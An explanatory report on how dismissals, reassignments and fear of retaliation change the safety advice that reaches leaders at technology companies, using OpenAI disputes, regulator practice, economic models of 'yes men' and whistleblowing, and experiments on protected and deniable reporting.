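# How dismissals and reassignments affect internal safety advice in organisations that build powerful technology

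## How safety advice reaches leaders, and where personnel decisions can change it

Companies that build powerful technology employ people to look for ways it could hurt someone and to recommend how to prevent or reduce that harm. In this report, safety advice means these internal recommendations, and the decision-maker is the person or body with the authority to accept or reject them. Decision-makers sometimes reject safety advice, and advisers sometimes lose their jobs, move to other roles or quit. It is harder than it looks to establish whether those departures change what leaders hear and what they accept.

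Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes court complaints against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling Canadian police about a user who, authorities say, later carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, and that public-relations officials overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers said the company had put its corporate interests before safety. If the complaints are right, the advice on Tumbler Ridge was blocked without anyone having to lose a job. The October dismissals do not by themselves establish that OpenAI rejected any particular recommendation.

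### From hazard to decision

Safety advice has to get through several stages. Someone notices a hazard and decides whether to mention it. A manager passes the concern up the line, tones it down, or withholds it. A decision-maker accepts or rejects the advice, and someone may then record what happened.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian reactors, has a standard that covers most of this sequence. In what it calls a safety conscious work environment, managers encourage staff to raise concerns. They review each concern promptly, rank it by its potential effect on safety, resolve it, and report back to the person who raised it. Managers can easily skip that last step, but an adviser who never learns what happened to a warning has less reason to give another.

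Noticing depends on access. A researcher who cannot see the test results cannot object to them, however brave or well protected.

Researchers call speaking up at work "voice". *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of what happens to people after they speak up, defines it as an employee's discretionary, well-meant attempt to change how an organisation works, expressed in words to someone inside it. The review distinguishes promotive voice (suggestions for improvement) from prohibitive voice (concerns about harmful practices). Most safety advice is prohibitive, which is riskier to offer because listeners may turn defensive and miss the good intention. Applying this research to safety teams requires some care because it treats voice as discretionary, and an investigator whose job is to file recommendations has less choice about speaking than an ordinary employee does, though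 still plenty of choice about how hard to press.

Employees may withhold advice out of fear or apathy. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) quote a man in information systems whose superiors told him to shut up when he questioned some policies. He said he could not afford to risk his job and had become a "yes man", so the organisation lost his advice even though he stayed. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology cites some evidence that apathy is more common than fear, with people saying nothing because they doubt that anything would change. Those people might well stay silent even in a company that had never dismissed anyone.

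Managers can stop advice without ill will, by not asking for ideas or by stifling the ones they receive. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* points to many managers' limited authority, and to reward systems that favour immediate results over changes that take time and disrupt work. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* traces silence across whole organisations partly to top managers' fear of negative feedback.

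In *A typology of organisational cultures*, Westrum (2004) tried to classify organisations in a way that would predict how safe they are. *The case for change*, a paper on the wellbeing of aviation workers, summarises his typology as pathological organisations that hide information, bureaucratic ones that restrain it and generative ones that value it. Westrum conceded that proof of a link between culture and safety was hard to find in medicine, the field he was writing for. His typology still covers something that a list of dismissals would miss, since an organisation can restrain information for years without dismissing or reassigning anyone.

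### Overruled advice and suppressed advice

Safety advice can be overruled, meaning that a decision-maker receives it and rejects it, or suppressed, meaning that someone withholds it, softens it or stops it before it reaches the decision-maker intact. A leader who overrules advice can explain the choice, but suppression can keep a leader from hearing a warning they might have agreed with.

Suppose, for illustration, that staff who notice a hazard speak up 80% of the time, managers pass on 70% of what they hear, and leaders accept half of what reaches them. Then 28% of the hazards that staff notice lead to action (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5). If a dismissal frightens staff and they speak up only 40% of the time, that share falls to 14%. Leaders still accept half of what reaches them, so an auditor who looks only at their acceptance rate will find no change. The rate could even rise if staff hold back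 only the advice they expect leaders to dislike.

Leaders can overrule safety advice without being at fault. The best-documented evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and must publish its internal reviews of the drugs it approves. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, read all 174 approval packages for novel drugs from 2011 to 2015. They found at least one disagreement among reviewers or agency leaders in 42 of them (24%), and in 12 the disagreement was over whether to approve the drug at all. All 12 ended in approval because the sample contained only approved drugs. In 11 of the 12, the FDA attached conditions, such as further study after the drug went on sale or a plan to manage its risks. The objectors may therefore have influenced the terms of approval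 even when they were overruled, but the study did not test this. It also did not check whether later safety problems proved them right.

The FDA also overrules its outside advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that between 2010 and 2021 the agency's decision differed from the advisory committee's vote in 25 of 207 votes on initial approvals (12%). In 20 of the 25, the agency approved a drug after a negative vote. In the other five, the committee voted in favour but the agency never approved the drug, so the party that overrules is sometimes the more cautious one. These figures show that overrulings happen regularly in a working system of advice. They don't show that a company's overrulings are sound, because committee members are not staff and the FDA does not profit from the drugs it approves.

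It also shows how much outsiders' view of disagreement depends on written records. MacGregor and colleagues could count only written disagreements, and they warned that the true number may be higher. They were also uneasy about the FDA's move towards publishing one integrated review instead of separate reviews from each discipline. After such a change, outsiders might see less disagreement even if reviewers argued as much as before.

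### What a personnel decision can do

The most obvious consequence of a dismissal is the removal effect, which is the loss of the advice that the departed person would have given. Its size depends on who else was looking for the same hazards. If three people each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a hazard, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 87.5%, and losing one person lowers it to 75%. If only one person had the skill or access to see the hazard, losing that person lowers the chance from 50% to zero. The number of departures is therefore a poor measure of the advice lost unless one also knows what each person could see that the others could not.

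The chilling effect occurs when the people who remain give less advice because they fear the same treatment. The nuclear industry has used the term for decades. According to the NRC, workers who believe that a colleague suffered for raising a concern may keep their own concerns to themselves. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), quotes a broader definition from an internal NRC study of reprisals. That definition includes inaction and policy changes among the possible causes, so a chilling effect can begin without a dismissal.

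It also does not need proof of retaliation, meaning a penalty for raising a concern. In 2000 NRC investigators looked into complaints at a research reactor at the University of Missouri-Columbia. They found no specific violation of the agency's requirements, but the NRC told the university that they had confirmed that staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns with management for fear of retaliation. An employer may also dismiss someone for good reason and still frighten other staff, if they do not know the reason or do not believe it.

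The selection effect is slower. As dissenters leave and the organisation hires or promotes other people, staff views move closer to those the leadership already held. This can happen even if nobody is afraid and the remaining staff say exactly what they think, so a survey asking whether they felt free to speak would not detect this change.

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, written during a run of departures in May 2024, gives an idea of how fast the mix of staff can change. In December 2023 OpenAI had announced research grants connected with Superalignment, its team for work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Apart from administrative and communications staff, the announcement listed ten contributors, three of whom were still at the company by the time of the article. This count covers only departures, while a selection effect also depends on who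 replaced those people and what the newcomers believed.

A reassignment leaves the person employed but changes their role, team or reporting line, and with it their access or authority. It can affect safety advice at almost any stage. Someone in a new role may lose the access that let them notice hazards. A change in reporting line may put a different manager, with other interests to protect, between the adviser and the organisation's leaders. This is presumably why the parties to the Tumbler Ridge litigation argue over whom OpenAI's investigators report to.

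When an organisation closes a team, the members who stay are reassigned. OpenAI said it was integrating the Superalignment team more deeply across its research when it shut the team down in May 2024. Researchers reassigned this way keep their knowledge and may work more closely with the people building the products, which could get their advice heard earlier. But they also lose a common leader who could take a shared objection to senior leaders. The reporting structure alone does not show which effect matters more.

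Resignation, like dismissal, removes an adviser from the organisation, but the adviser may continue to give the same advice from outside. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote publicly on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This was no longer safety advice in the sense above, because he was speaking from outside the organisation, but it might still have reached the same leaders through the press or a regulator. Going public can also cost an adviser money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left the month before, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI later.

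Leike also says he had disagreed with the leadership over priorities for quite some time before he resigned. By his account, he resigned because he had lost the argument, so his resignation cannot be the reason he lost it.

### Would the advice have fared better?

To judge whether a personnel decision changed safety advice, we need to ask whether staff would have given the advice, and whether the decision-maker would have heard and accepted it, if the person had stayed. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, and several other explanations can account for the same visible facts.

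The advice may have been weak. This is easy to forget in hindsight, because outsiders mostly hear about rejected warnings when harm follows, and seldom hear about false alarms that leaders rightly ignored.

Leaders may also have weighed other concerns. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, OpenAI's leaders declined the Tumbler Ridge referral on the grounds that it did not meet a "higher threshold" for reporting, and the company also cited the user's privacy. That may have been a terrible judgement, but it was a judgement about the advice itself, and no dismissal is needed to explain it.

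A dismissed employee may have committed real misconduct. OpenAI gives that account of the October 2026 dismissals, but the researchers reject it and say the stated reason was a pretext. A dismissal can involve both misconduct and pretext, because an employee can break a rule that the employer enforces only against critics. The way to find out is to look at what happened to others who broke the same rule. Even when a dismissal is justified, the organisation still loses an adviser. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that, whatever the truth about the October case, the company has fewer good safety researchers and people will speak less freely.

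Commercial pressure is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A company in a hurry to release a product has a motive to reject safety advice that would delay it, and may also dismiss an adviser who keeps giving that advice. Overrulings and dismissals would then rise together even though neither caused the other, and keeping the adviser would have changed little. To tell whether the dismissal itself mattered, researchers would want to see how leaders treated similar advice, under similar pressure, when the adviser kept the job.

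Few cases allow such a clear comparison, but four questions can partly substitute for one. The first is whether anyone recorded the advice. Without a record, the only evidence is memory, usually that of people with a stake in the outcome. The second is whether the advice reached the decision-maker. If it didn't, the report on the case should explain how it was suppressed, and the leader's reasons are irrelevant. The third is what reason the decision-maker gave for rejecting the advice, which can be checked against what they knew at the time. The fourth is whether the dismissal or reassignment came before the overruling, after it, or not at all.

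The order of events can rule out a dismissal as the cause of a rejected recommendation. If a leader rejects a recommendation in March and dismisses its author in June, the dismissal can affect only later advice. It may stop the author from raising the recommendation again or giving other advice, and it may lead colleagues to withhold theirs. A dismissal in January could have caused the rejection, but the timing does not prove it, because the same pressure may have led to both decisions. A threat can also affect advice before anyone is dismissed. If the leader threatened the author in February, the author may have softened the March recommendation, so the relevant date is that of the threat.

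## What formal models predict when advisers can be dismissed

When a leader threatens an adviser and then gets a mild recommendation, nobody can observe what the adviser would have written without the threat. Economists can compare the two cases in a formal model of a hypothetical organisation. They specify a few players, what each one knows and what each one wants, then work out what everyone would do in their own interests, with and without the threat. Economists can use this comparison to show that fear of dismissal is enough to distort advice, and under which conditions, but not how large the distortion is at any real company, because they either made up the model's numbers or left them as variables.

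### Leaving, speaking up and agreeing

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970), the best-known work on the subject, relies mostly on words rather than mathematics. It distinguishes two responses to an organisation in decline. People can leave (or, if they are customers, buy elsewhere), which Hirschman called exit, or stay and press for change from within, which he called voice. In both cases, members have noticed that something is wrong and managers may not have. A resignation alerts the managers but may not tell them the reason, while a complaint usually does.

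Departures can also reduce internal criticism. Hirschman argued that the people who care most about quality are often the best at pressing for change and also the first to leave, so an organisation may hear fewer complaints as it gets worse. Loyalty helps by keeping these people there long enough to argue. The possibility that they will leave gives their arguments some weight, at least when managers would hate to lose them. An adviser whom the leaders would be glad to lose has no such leverage, and leaders who can dismiss people at will can threaten the adviser with dismissal.

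These predictions depend on an assumption about why the organisation is failing. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* starts from a decline with random causes, which managers could reverse if they gave it their attention and energy, and voice works by getting that attention. If leaders have already heard the warning and decided to accept the risk, more voice may achieve nothing. Jan Leike's account of his resignation from OpenAI sounds more like the second case.

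Many advisers neither leave nor fight, but drift towards what the boss already thinks. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this can happen even when the boss wants the truth. *Why Yes Men*, a post about the paper on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the set-up. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity, such as the best setting for part of a design, and a worker can form a better estimate by working harder at it. Neither will ever learn the true value, so the boss can judge the worker's effort only by comparing the two estimates, and rewards the worker when they are close. This gives the worker a reason to find out what the boss thinks and shade the report towards it.

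Suppose an adviser's tests point to a 20% chance of failure, and the adviser has gathered that the boss expects about 5%. The adviser will look more competent to this boss by reporting 12% than by reporting 20%. The boss may even feel reassured that someone else checked and got a fairly close figure, although the adviser based the 12% partly on the boss's own guess.

Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up performance incentives altogether to keep its workers honest. His paper is about incentive contracts, but dismissal should work in much the same way wherever the boss treats disagreement as a sign of poor work. The result assumes that nobody finds out the truth later, which is realistic for safety advice. If leaders heed a warning about a rare accident and it doesn't happen, nobody learns whether it would have happened otherwise. But an adviser who can point to a decisive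 test has less need to guess the boss's opinion.

Other economists have questioned how general the result is. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a firm with better-designed contracts can get both effort and honest reports. Yes-men would then be a product of crude rewards, and a firm could in principle get rid of them. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias objects that a boss who wanted independent estimates would hide his own view until the last moment, but real bosses with yes-men tend to make their views plain. The post suggests that they do so because their own bosses judge them by whether their staff agree with them. That would be worse for safety advice, since such a boss wants agreement itself, but the idea is a conjecture and the post has no formal model of it.

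### Managers who fear able subordinates

An organisation can also lose advice at the hiring stage, before there is anyone to dismiss. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2004) models a principal, a manager and a worker who could replace the manager. The manager knows whether he is good at his job, but the principal does not. The manager recruits the worker, and they soon learn each other's ability. The principal sees only whether their joint project succeeds, unless the worker bypasses the manager and brings proof that she is better than he is. The principal then dismisses him and promotes her.

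This puts an incompetent manager in a bind, because an able worker makes the project more likely to succeed but may also expose him. In the version of the paper from 2001, Friebel and Raith derive his chance of keeping his job, which in simplified notation is

a(1 − φ)g + (1 − a)b

where a is the probability that he hires an able worker, φ is the probability that her message gets through to the principal, and g and b are the chances that the project succeeds with an able worker and with a weak one. Take g as 40% and b as 20%, purely for illustration. If no message can get through, he keeps his job 40% of the time with an able worker and 20% of the time with a weak one, so he wants the able one. If messages get through 80% of the time, his chance with an able worker drops to 8%, while with a weak one it is still 20%. The balance tips where φ passes 1 − b/g, which is 50% here. Beyond that point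 he will go to some trouble to hire somebody weak.

Friebel and Raith conclude that a firm can gain by making staff communicate through a chain of command, because managers then have less to fear from good recruits. In their model, a strict chain of command is more profitable than complete openness if the principal has no control over hiring, gets nothing else from open communication and gives the future no more weight than the present.

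This result counts against giving safety staff a direct line to the board, but it applies to them only in part. In the model, the worker's message is that she is better than her boss, and it contains nothing about hazards. Friebel and Raith include other benefits of openness in a separate term, and the best level of openness rises with that term. News of a hazard would belong there, and the term might be large at a company whose products could do great harm. The model also assumes that the worker is eligible for her manager's job, so Friebel and Raith expect firms to restrict such messages less for specialist staff than for line managers. A safety researcher who takes a warning to the board is seldom after her manager's job, although he may still lose it because of the warning.

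Friebel and Raith discuss remedies that protect the manager. A firm can promise him severance pay if he loses his job even though his unit did well, or it can guarantee his job, roughly as universities do with tenure. They think a guarantee usually works less well because it also protects a manager whose projects fail. Most proposals to keep advice flowing would protect the person giving it, whereas these remedies make the boss feel secure, so that he may be more willing to hire, train and listen to a subordinate.

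### Threats against people who report

The danger to an adviser is more direct when the report concerns the conduct of a manager who can retaliate. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, modelled this with three players: an agent who may misbehave, a monitor (the potential whistleblower) who can send a message about him, and a principal who receives the message and decides whether to intervene. The principal cannot verify the message. The agent learns about it from what the principal does, and he can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

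If a principal intervenes after every report and never otherwise, each intervention reveals that the monitor reported. The agent's threat of retaliation is then very effective, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that a principal who is too responsive ends up receiving no reports. She has to make her interventions reveal less by sometimes intervening without a report and sometimes not intervening after one.

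Suppose the principal intervenes 70% of the time after a report and 30% of the time without one, and the agent retaliates against the monitor after every intervention. Reporting then raises the monitor's risk of punishment from 30% to 70%, rather than from zero to 100% as it would if the principal intervened after every report and never without one. The drawback is that the principal wastes effort on needless inspections and ignores some true warnings, so an occasional ignored warning might even be a sign that she is protecting her sources. Economists have since tested a related idea on workers in a field experiment on protected reporting.

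The model assumes that the principal wants the information and that someone else retaliates. These assumptions fit a board that receives reports about a divisional manager, but not a chief executive who both rejects the advice and dismisses the adviser, unless a board or regulator acts as the principal. Blurring also gives little protection to an adviser who was the only person with access to the relevant information if the principal's questions reveal that someone passed it on.

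Chassang and Padró i Miquel caution that a policy affects who sends reports, which complicates using those reports to judge whether the policy works. A company may receive fewer complaints after a dismissal because it has fewer hazards or because its staff are more frightened.

### How much advice one dismissal can remove

An invented example shows how the chilling effect can be much larger than the removal effect. Five specialists each have a 40% chance, independently, of reporting a certain hazard. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the company has a 92% chance of receiving at least one report. If it removes one specialist and the others' chances stay the same, that falls to 87%. If the removal also frightens the other four, so that each has only a 15% chance of reporting, it falls to 48%.

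Leaders may not act on a lone objector, so it is worth working out the chance of two or more reports as well.

| Situation | At least one report | At least two reports |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists at 40% each | 92% | 66% |
| One removed, four still at 40% | 87% | 52% |
| All five remain, frightened, at 15% each | 56% | 16% |
| One removed, four frightened, at 15% each | 48% | 11% |

With these numbers, most of the loss comes from advisers' fear of being dismissed, so a threat that is never carried out does far more damage than a dismissal that frightens nobody.

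The balance reverses if only one of the five could see the hazard. Her departure would cut the chance of a report from 40% to zero, and protecting the remaining staff from retaliation would not raise it.

Real specialists are also unlikely to be independent. If all five rely on the same test and react to it identically, they either all report or all stay silent, and the chance of a report is 40% whether there are five of them or four. But people may also wait for one another. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, modelled victims deciding whether to report an abuser who would face a heavy punishment, and found that each victim's decision to report gives the others more reason to report. If safety specialists behave like that, losing the one who usually speaks first could silence colleagues who have no fear of dismissal but don't want to report alone. Victims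 of abuse and engineers with doubts about a product are in rather different positions, so this is only a possibility to look for in actual cases.

### What a leader can infer from silence

Fear does further damage when leaders don't know about it, because they keep treating silence as good news. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how misleading this assumption can be.

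Again the figures are only an illustration. A leader thinks that any given project has a 10% chance of containing a serious hazard. An adviser objects 80% of the time when the hazard is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. If the adviser says nothing, the probability of a hazard is

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 2.4%

For example, if 100 of 1,000 projects are hazardous, and the adviser objects to 80 of the hazardous ones and 90 of the safe ones, then 830 projects receive no objection. Of those, 20 are hazardous.

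After the company dismisses somebody, the adviser becomes more careful and objects to only 30% of hazardous projects and 5% of safe ones. The adviser now stays silent on 925 projects, 70 of them hazardous, so a project that draws no objection has a 7.6% chance of being hazardous. A leader who assumes the adviser is as outspoken as before still puts that chance at 2.4%.

Whether the gap matters depends on how the leader uses the number. If the rule is to launch whenever the risk is below 5%, a leader who hasn't noticed the change launches all 925 projects. These include 50 hazardous ones that the adviser would previously have stopped, and no one overruled an objection in any of those 50 cases. A leader who has noticed is better calibrated but not much better off, because the risk is 7.6% when the adviser is silent and 40% when the adviser objects. Both are above the limit, so this leader launches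 nothing without another source of information. Before the dismissal, 810 safe projects would have gone ahead, so even a leader who cared mainly about launch dates would have a reason to want an adviser who feels free to object.

Fear could also make the remaining objections more reliable. Suppose the frightened adviser still raises 30% of the real hazards but objects to only 1% of safe projects, having dropped the weaker complaints. When the adviser objects, the chance of a hazard is then 77%, compared with 47% before the dismissal. Leaders would see fewer but better objections, and might reasonably conclude that the advice had improved. But when the adviser stays silent, the chance of a hazard would be 7.3%, three times what it was before.

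In *Groupthink*, Bénabou models people who would rather not believe bad news, and finds that their denial is contagious when it harms the others around them. Such staff would sincerely report that all is well. A leader who saw fewer objections could not tell from the numbers alone whether staff were scared or had talked themselves into optimism, and a guarantee against dismissal would help only if they were scared.

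### Keeping dissenters or dismissing them

In the models discussed so far, a dissenter is useful because of the information he or she passes on. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, found that a dissenter can also be useful without saying anything. Their model has a decision-maker, who knows something about which project is best, and an implementer, who carries out the project but may know nothing about which is best. Each personally prefers some projects to others. The decision-maker needs the implementer's effort, and the implementer works harder on a project that he or she likes or believes in.

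A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A leader would gain 10 from the success of a pet project and 7 from the success of a safer alternative. With loyal staff, either project has an 80% chance of success, so the leader expects 8 from the pet project and 5.6 from the alternative, and picks the pet project every time, even when the evidence is against it. Staff who prefer the alternative will put only half-hearted effort into the pet project, which cuts its chance of success to 40%. The leader then expects only 4 from it and picks the alternative.

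Dissent also makes the leader's choices more credible. If everyone knows that the staff are sceptical and the leader still goes ahead with a pet project, they can infer that the evidence for it must be strong, and work harder than they otherwise would. In a company full of loyalists, they could infer nothing from the same choice, because the leader would have made it whatever the evidence.

A drawback of employing sceptical staff is that they may put less effort into a project that was the right choice. In Landier and colleagues' model, the best amount of dissent therefore depends on how much the leader's decisions need a check and how much the work suffers when staff are reluctant. The main assumption is that the leader cannot do without the dissenter's effort. Engineers who build the product have this leverage, but a safety adviser who only writes memos doesn't, unless the company lets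 the adviser withhold approval. In a later application to banks, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar modelled a risk manager with this power over a trader's investments and studied when the arrangement fails.

A little evidence from real firms points the same way. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) counted top executives as independent if they had joined the firm before the current chief executive took over, and found that firms with a smaller share of independent executives tended to be less profitable. This is consistent with dissenters restraining leaders from bad decisions, but it is a correlation, and poor profits may have led chief executives to replace the old executives.

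The same arithmetic can also support dismissal. If an adviser objects to 95% of hazardous projects and 90% of safe ones, an objection raises the estimated risk only from 10% to 10.5%. Bias, poor judgement or a wish to block rivals' projects could produce such a record. A leader loses very little by overruling these objections, and gains a great deal by replacing this adviser with the more discriminating one in the earlier example, whose objections raised the risk to 47%.

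Dismissing a specialist who leaks secrets can protect the flow of advice. Suppose that one of the five specialists passes secrets to outsiders, and leaders respond by restricting what all five may see, so that each one's chance of reporting a hazard drops from 40% to 25%. The chance of at least one report is then 76%. If leaders had instead dismissed the leaker and left the other four specialists' access unchanged, it would have been 87%.

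An organisation also needs people who will carry out decisions they argued against. The half-hearted staff who kept the leader from pursuing a bad pet project would be just as half-hearted about a good one, and safety measures need willing staff as much as product launches do.

Leaders have options short of dismissal. They can overrule a poor adviser, though that person then keeps the post. They can also set rules for disagreement. In *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent*, Argyres and Mui used a game-theoretic model to show how balanced rules that require dissenters to argue logically can bring out useful objections while limiting opportunistic ones.

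Much then depends on why the remaining staff think their colleague was dismissed. In the leak example, removing the leaker is better than restricting everyone's access only if the other four each keep at least a 30% chance of reporting a hazard. If they believe their colleague was dismissed for leaking, they may well stay near 40%. If they suspect the leak was a pretext for punishing disagreement, they could drop to 15%, and the company would have done better to keep the leaker and restrict everyone's access. No model can supply the actual figure for a real team, because it depends on what those people have seen happen to their colleagues.

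## What experiments show about speaking up and being heard

Economists can use models to predict what a frightened adviser would do, but real people may behave differently. Experimenters test these predictions by randomly assigning people to different conditions, such as with and without protection for those who report. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck comes from the conditions.

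### Protecting people who report

In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) had 648 students at the University of Hamburg play a workplace game for money. In each of 30 rounds, an employer chooses whether to misbehave, which earns her 50 points and takes up to 70 from an innocent third party. An employee then decides whether to report her. A prosecutor, who sees only whether there is a report, decides whether to pay for an investigation. An investigation always reveals the truth, and a guilty employer is fined 60 points. The employer can then dismiss the employee, who in that case loses the round's wage of 40 points.

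Half of the employees are more productive than the replacement the employer would get, and half are less. An employer who cared only about money would keep the more productive ones and dismiss the others, whether or not they had reported her. In the main comparison, 120 students played without protection, and another 120 played under a rule that barred the employer from dismissing anyone who had sent a report, even a false one.

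When employees had no protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported and only 1% of those who kept quiet. These dismissals look like punishment, because each one lost the employer 10 points in output.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 64% | 89% |
| Unproductive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% |
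| Productive employees who reported when there was none | 14% | 38% |
| Unproductive employees who reported when there was none | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misbehaviour that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection clearly got more people to speak, but it did not help the prosecutors catch more employers. Without protection, productive employees whose employers had misbehaved reported it 64% of the time, and prosecutors investigated 93% of reports, so the chance of a report that led to an investigation was about 60%. With protection, the reporting rate rose to 89% but the investigation rate fell to 65%, which left that chance at about 58%.

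An unproductive employee could keep her wage only by sending a report. In an earlier version of the paper, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017) blamed false reports for weakening the prosecutors' incentive to investigate. They are more cautious in the final paper because of two further versions of the game. In one, an employee gained protection only if the prosecutor investigated her report. In the other, the investigation also had to find misbehaviour. This extra condition cut false reports by unproductive employees from 72% to 19%, while true reports stayed about as common. The share of reports that were true rose from 54% to 76%, yet prosecutors investigated 79% of reports in both versions. They were more sceptical of these reports than of the less reliable ones that unprotected employees had sent.

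Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that the prosecutors may have underestimated the value of protected people's reports. If company leaders reason the same way, a safety adviser with a guaranteed job might speak up more often but be less persuasive. This is a guess, and company leaders, unlike these prosecutors, may also lose money by acting on a true warning.

The same experiment contains better evidence on the threat of dismissal itself. In the main comparison, unprotected employees of low productivity had little to lose by reporting, because employers dismissed nearly all of them anyway. Another pair of treatments, with 232 students, removed the employer's financial reason to dismiss them by making the replacement no more productive than they were. Without protection, employers then dismissed 77% of those who reported and 18% of those who stayed silent. These employees reported 48% of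 real misbehaviour, compared with 76% when they expected to lose the job regardless. With protection they reported 95%. Employers misbehaved towards this group's third parties 32% of the time with protection and 50% without it, so protection also seems to have deterred some employers in this setting.

So people spoke up less when they could keep their jobs by staying quiet. This is a small-scale example of the chilling effect, although the employees were reacting to a risk to themselves and had not seen an employer punish a colleague.

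### Complaints that people can deny

A ban on retaliation doesn't stop the employer from knowing who complained. The garbled interventions in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model instead keep the employer from being certain who did. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tried a version of this idea with 2,245 workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The company's senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated staff.

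Interviewers phoned the workers outside working hours and asked whether, in the past year, their line supervisor had threatened them, physically harmed them or sexually harassed them. For some workers, chosen at random, the survey system recorded the answers as given. For the others, it kept every "yes" but changed a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". The interviewers explained this before asking the questions. Boudreau and her co-authors call the method hard garbling.

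Suppose 100 workers answer and 10 of them want to complain. The system records those 10 complaints, and turns about 18 of the 90 "no" answers into complaints as well, so the file shows 28. A supervisor who got hold of the file and found a "yes" next to a worker's name could not tell whether she had complained. The chance would be 10 in 28, or 36%. The researchers can still recover the true total, because they know how often the system changes an answer. If r is the share who meant to complain, the recorded share is r + 0.2(1 − r), and solving for r gives

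(0.28 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.10

which is the 10 workers in 100 that we started with.

Statisticians have used a similar method since the 1960s, in which the respondent privately rolls a die and says "yes" on certain numbers whatever the truth. But frightened people say "no" even when they roll one of those numbers, and once enough of them do, a "yes" again points to a real complaint. Hard garbling prevents respondents from doing this, but the respondent has to trust the survey organisation to do what it promised, and the interviewer still hears her real answer.

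In the control group, which got direct questions and no other treatment, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Hard garbling raised these rates by 4.5, 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points. The relative increases are 45%, 290% and 271%, but the last two are so large partly because very few workers in the control group reported physical or sexual harassment. Boudreau and colleagues also tested having a friendly conversation before the sensitive questions, and leaving out questions about the worker's team. Neither had a clear effect on its own.

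The workers seem to have been responding to the deniability, rather than being confused or trusting the researchers more because of the long explanation. About 9% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but counting all of those workers as having answered "no" reduced the increases only to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. The researchers also asked everyone a fourth sensitive question directly, about supervisors obstructing requests for leave, and workers in the garbled group were no more likely to say "yes" to it. The researchers accept that they still can't fully rule out an effect of the long explanation on trust. They suggest a follow-up in which the system changes only one answer in 100, to test whether the reassuring words alone would increase "yes" answers.

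Unlike in the game run by Mechtenberg and her co-authors, nobody could check whether the extra complaints in this survey were true. Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that ambitious workers were using the survey against their supervisors. Factories tend to promote people with at least eight years of schooling, so false complaints of this kind should have come mainly from those workers, but the researchers found no consistent pattern. However, senior management saw the complaints only as totals. Some workers might behave differently if a recorded "yes" could prevent a supervisor's promotion.

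A technology company could use the same method to ask safety staff whether they had held back an objection in the past six months. If five of its 50 safety staff had done so, and the system changed each "no" to "yes" independently with a 20% chance, the corrected estimate would typically be off by about three people, which is a lot when the true figure is five. Boudreau and colleagues reduced this problem by fixing in advance how many answers are recorded as "yes" whatever the person said. With exactly 10 of the 50 answers chosen at random for this, the typical error falls to about one person, but staff are somewhat less protected if the data leak.

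Even with a perfect estimate, the company would know only that staff were suppressing advice, and someone would still have to say what the hazard was. The Bangladesh survey also gives a reason not to wait for a second person to speak up. Among teams where at least one worker was willing to report threats, the chance of a second such report was only 17%, and for sexual harassment it was 8%.

### How managers receive an objection

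When an adviser speaks up, the manager judges both the advice and the adviser. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compared challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, with supportive voice, which defends them. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises his three studies. In data from 281 restaurants, employees who challenged more got lower performance ratings. This was a survey, so the lower ratings may have another cause. Weaker employees may have had more to complain about, or managers may have been rating something else that went with a challenging manner.

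Burris gave 45 business students and working professionals written material about an imaginary employee who spoke up in either a challenging or a supportive way. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. The participants had no history with the employee that could explain the difference, but the sample was small and nobody had to work with the employee afterwards.

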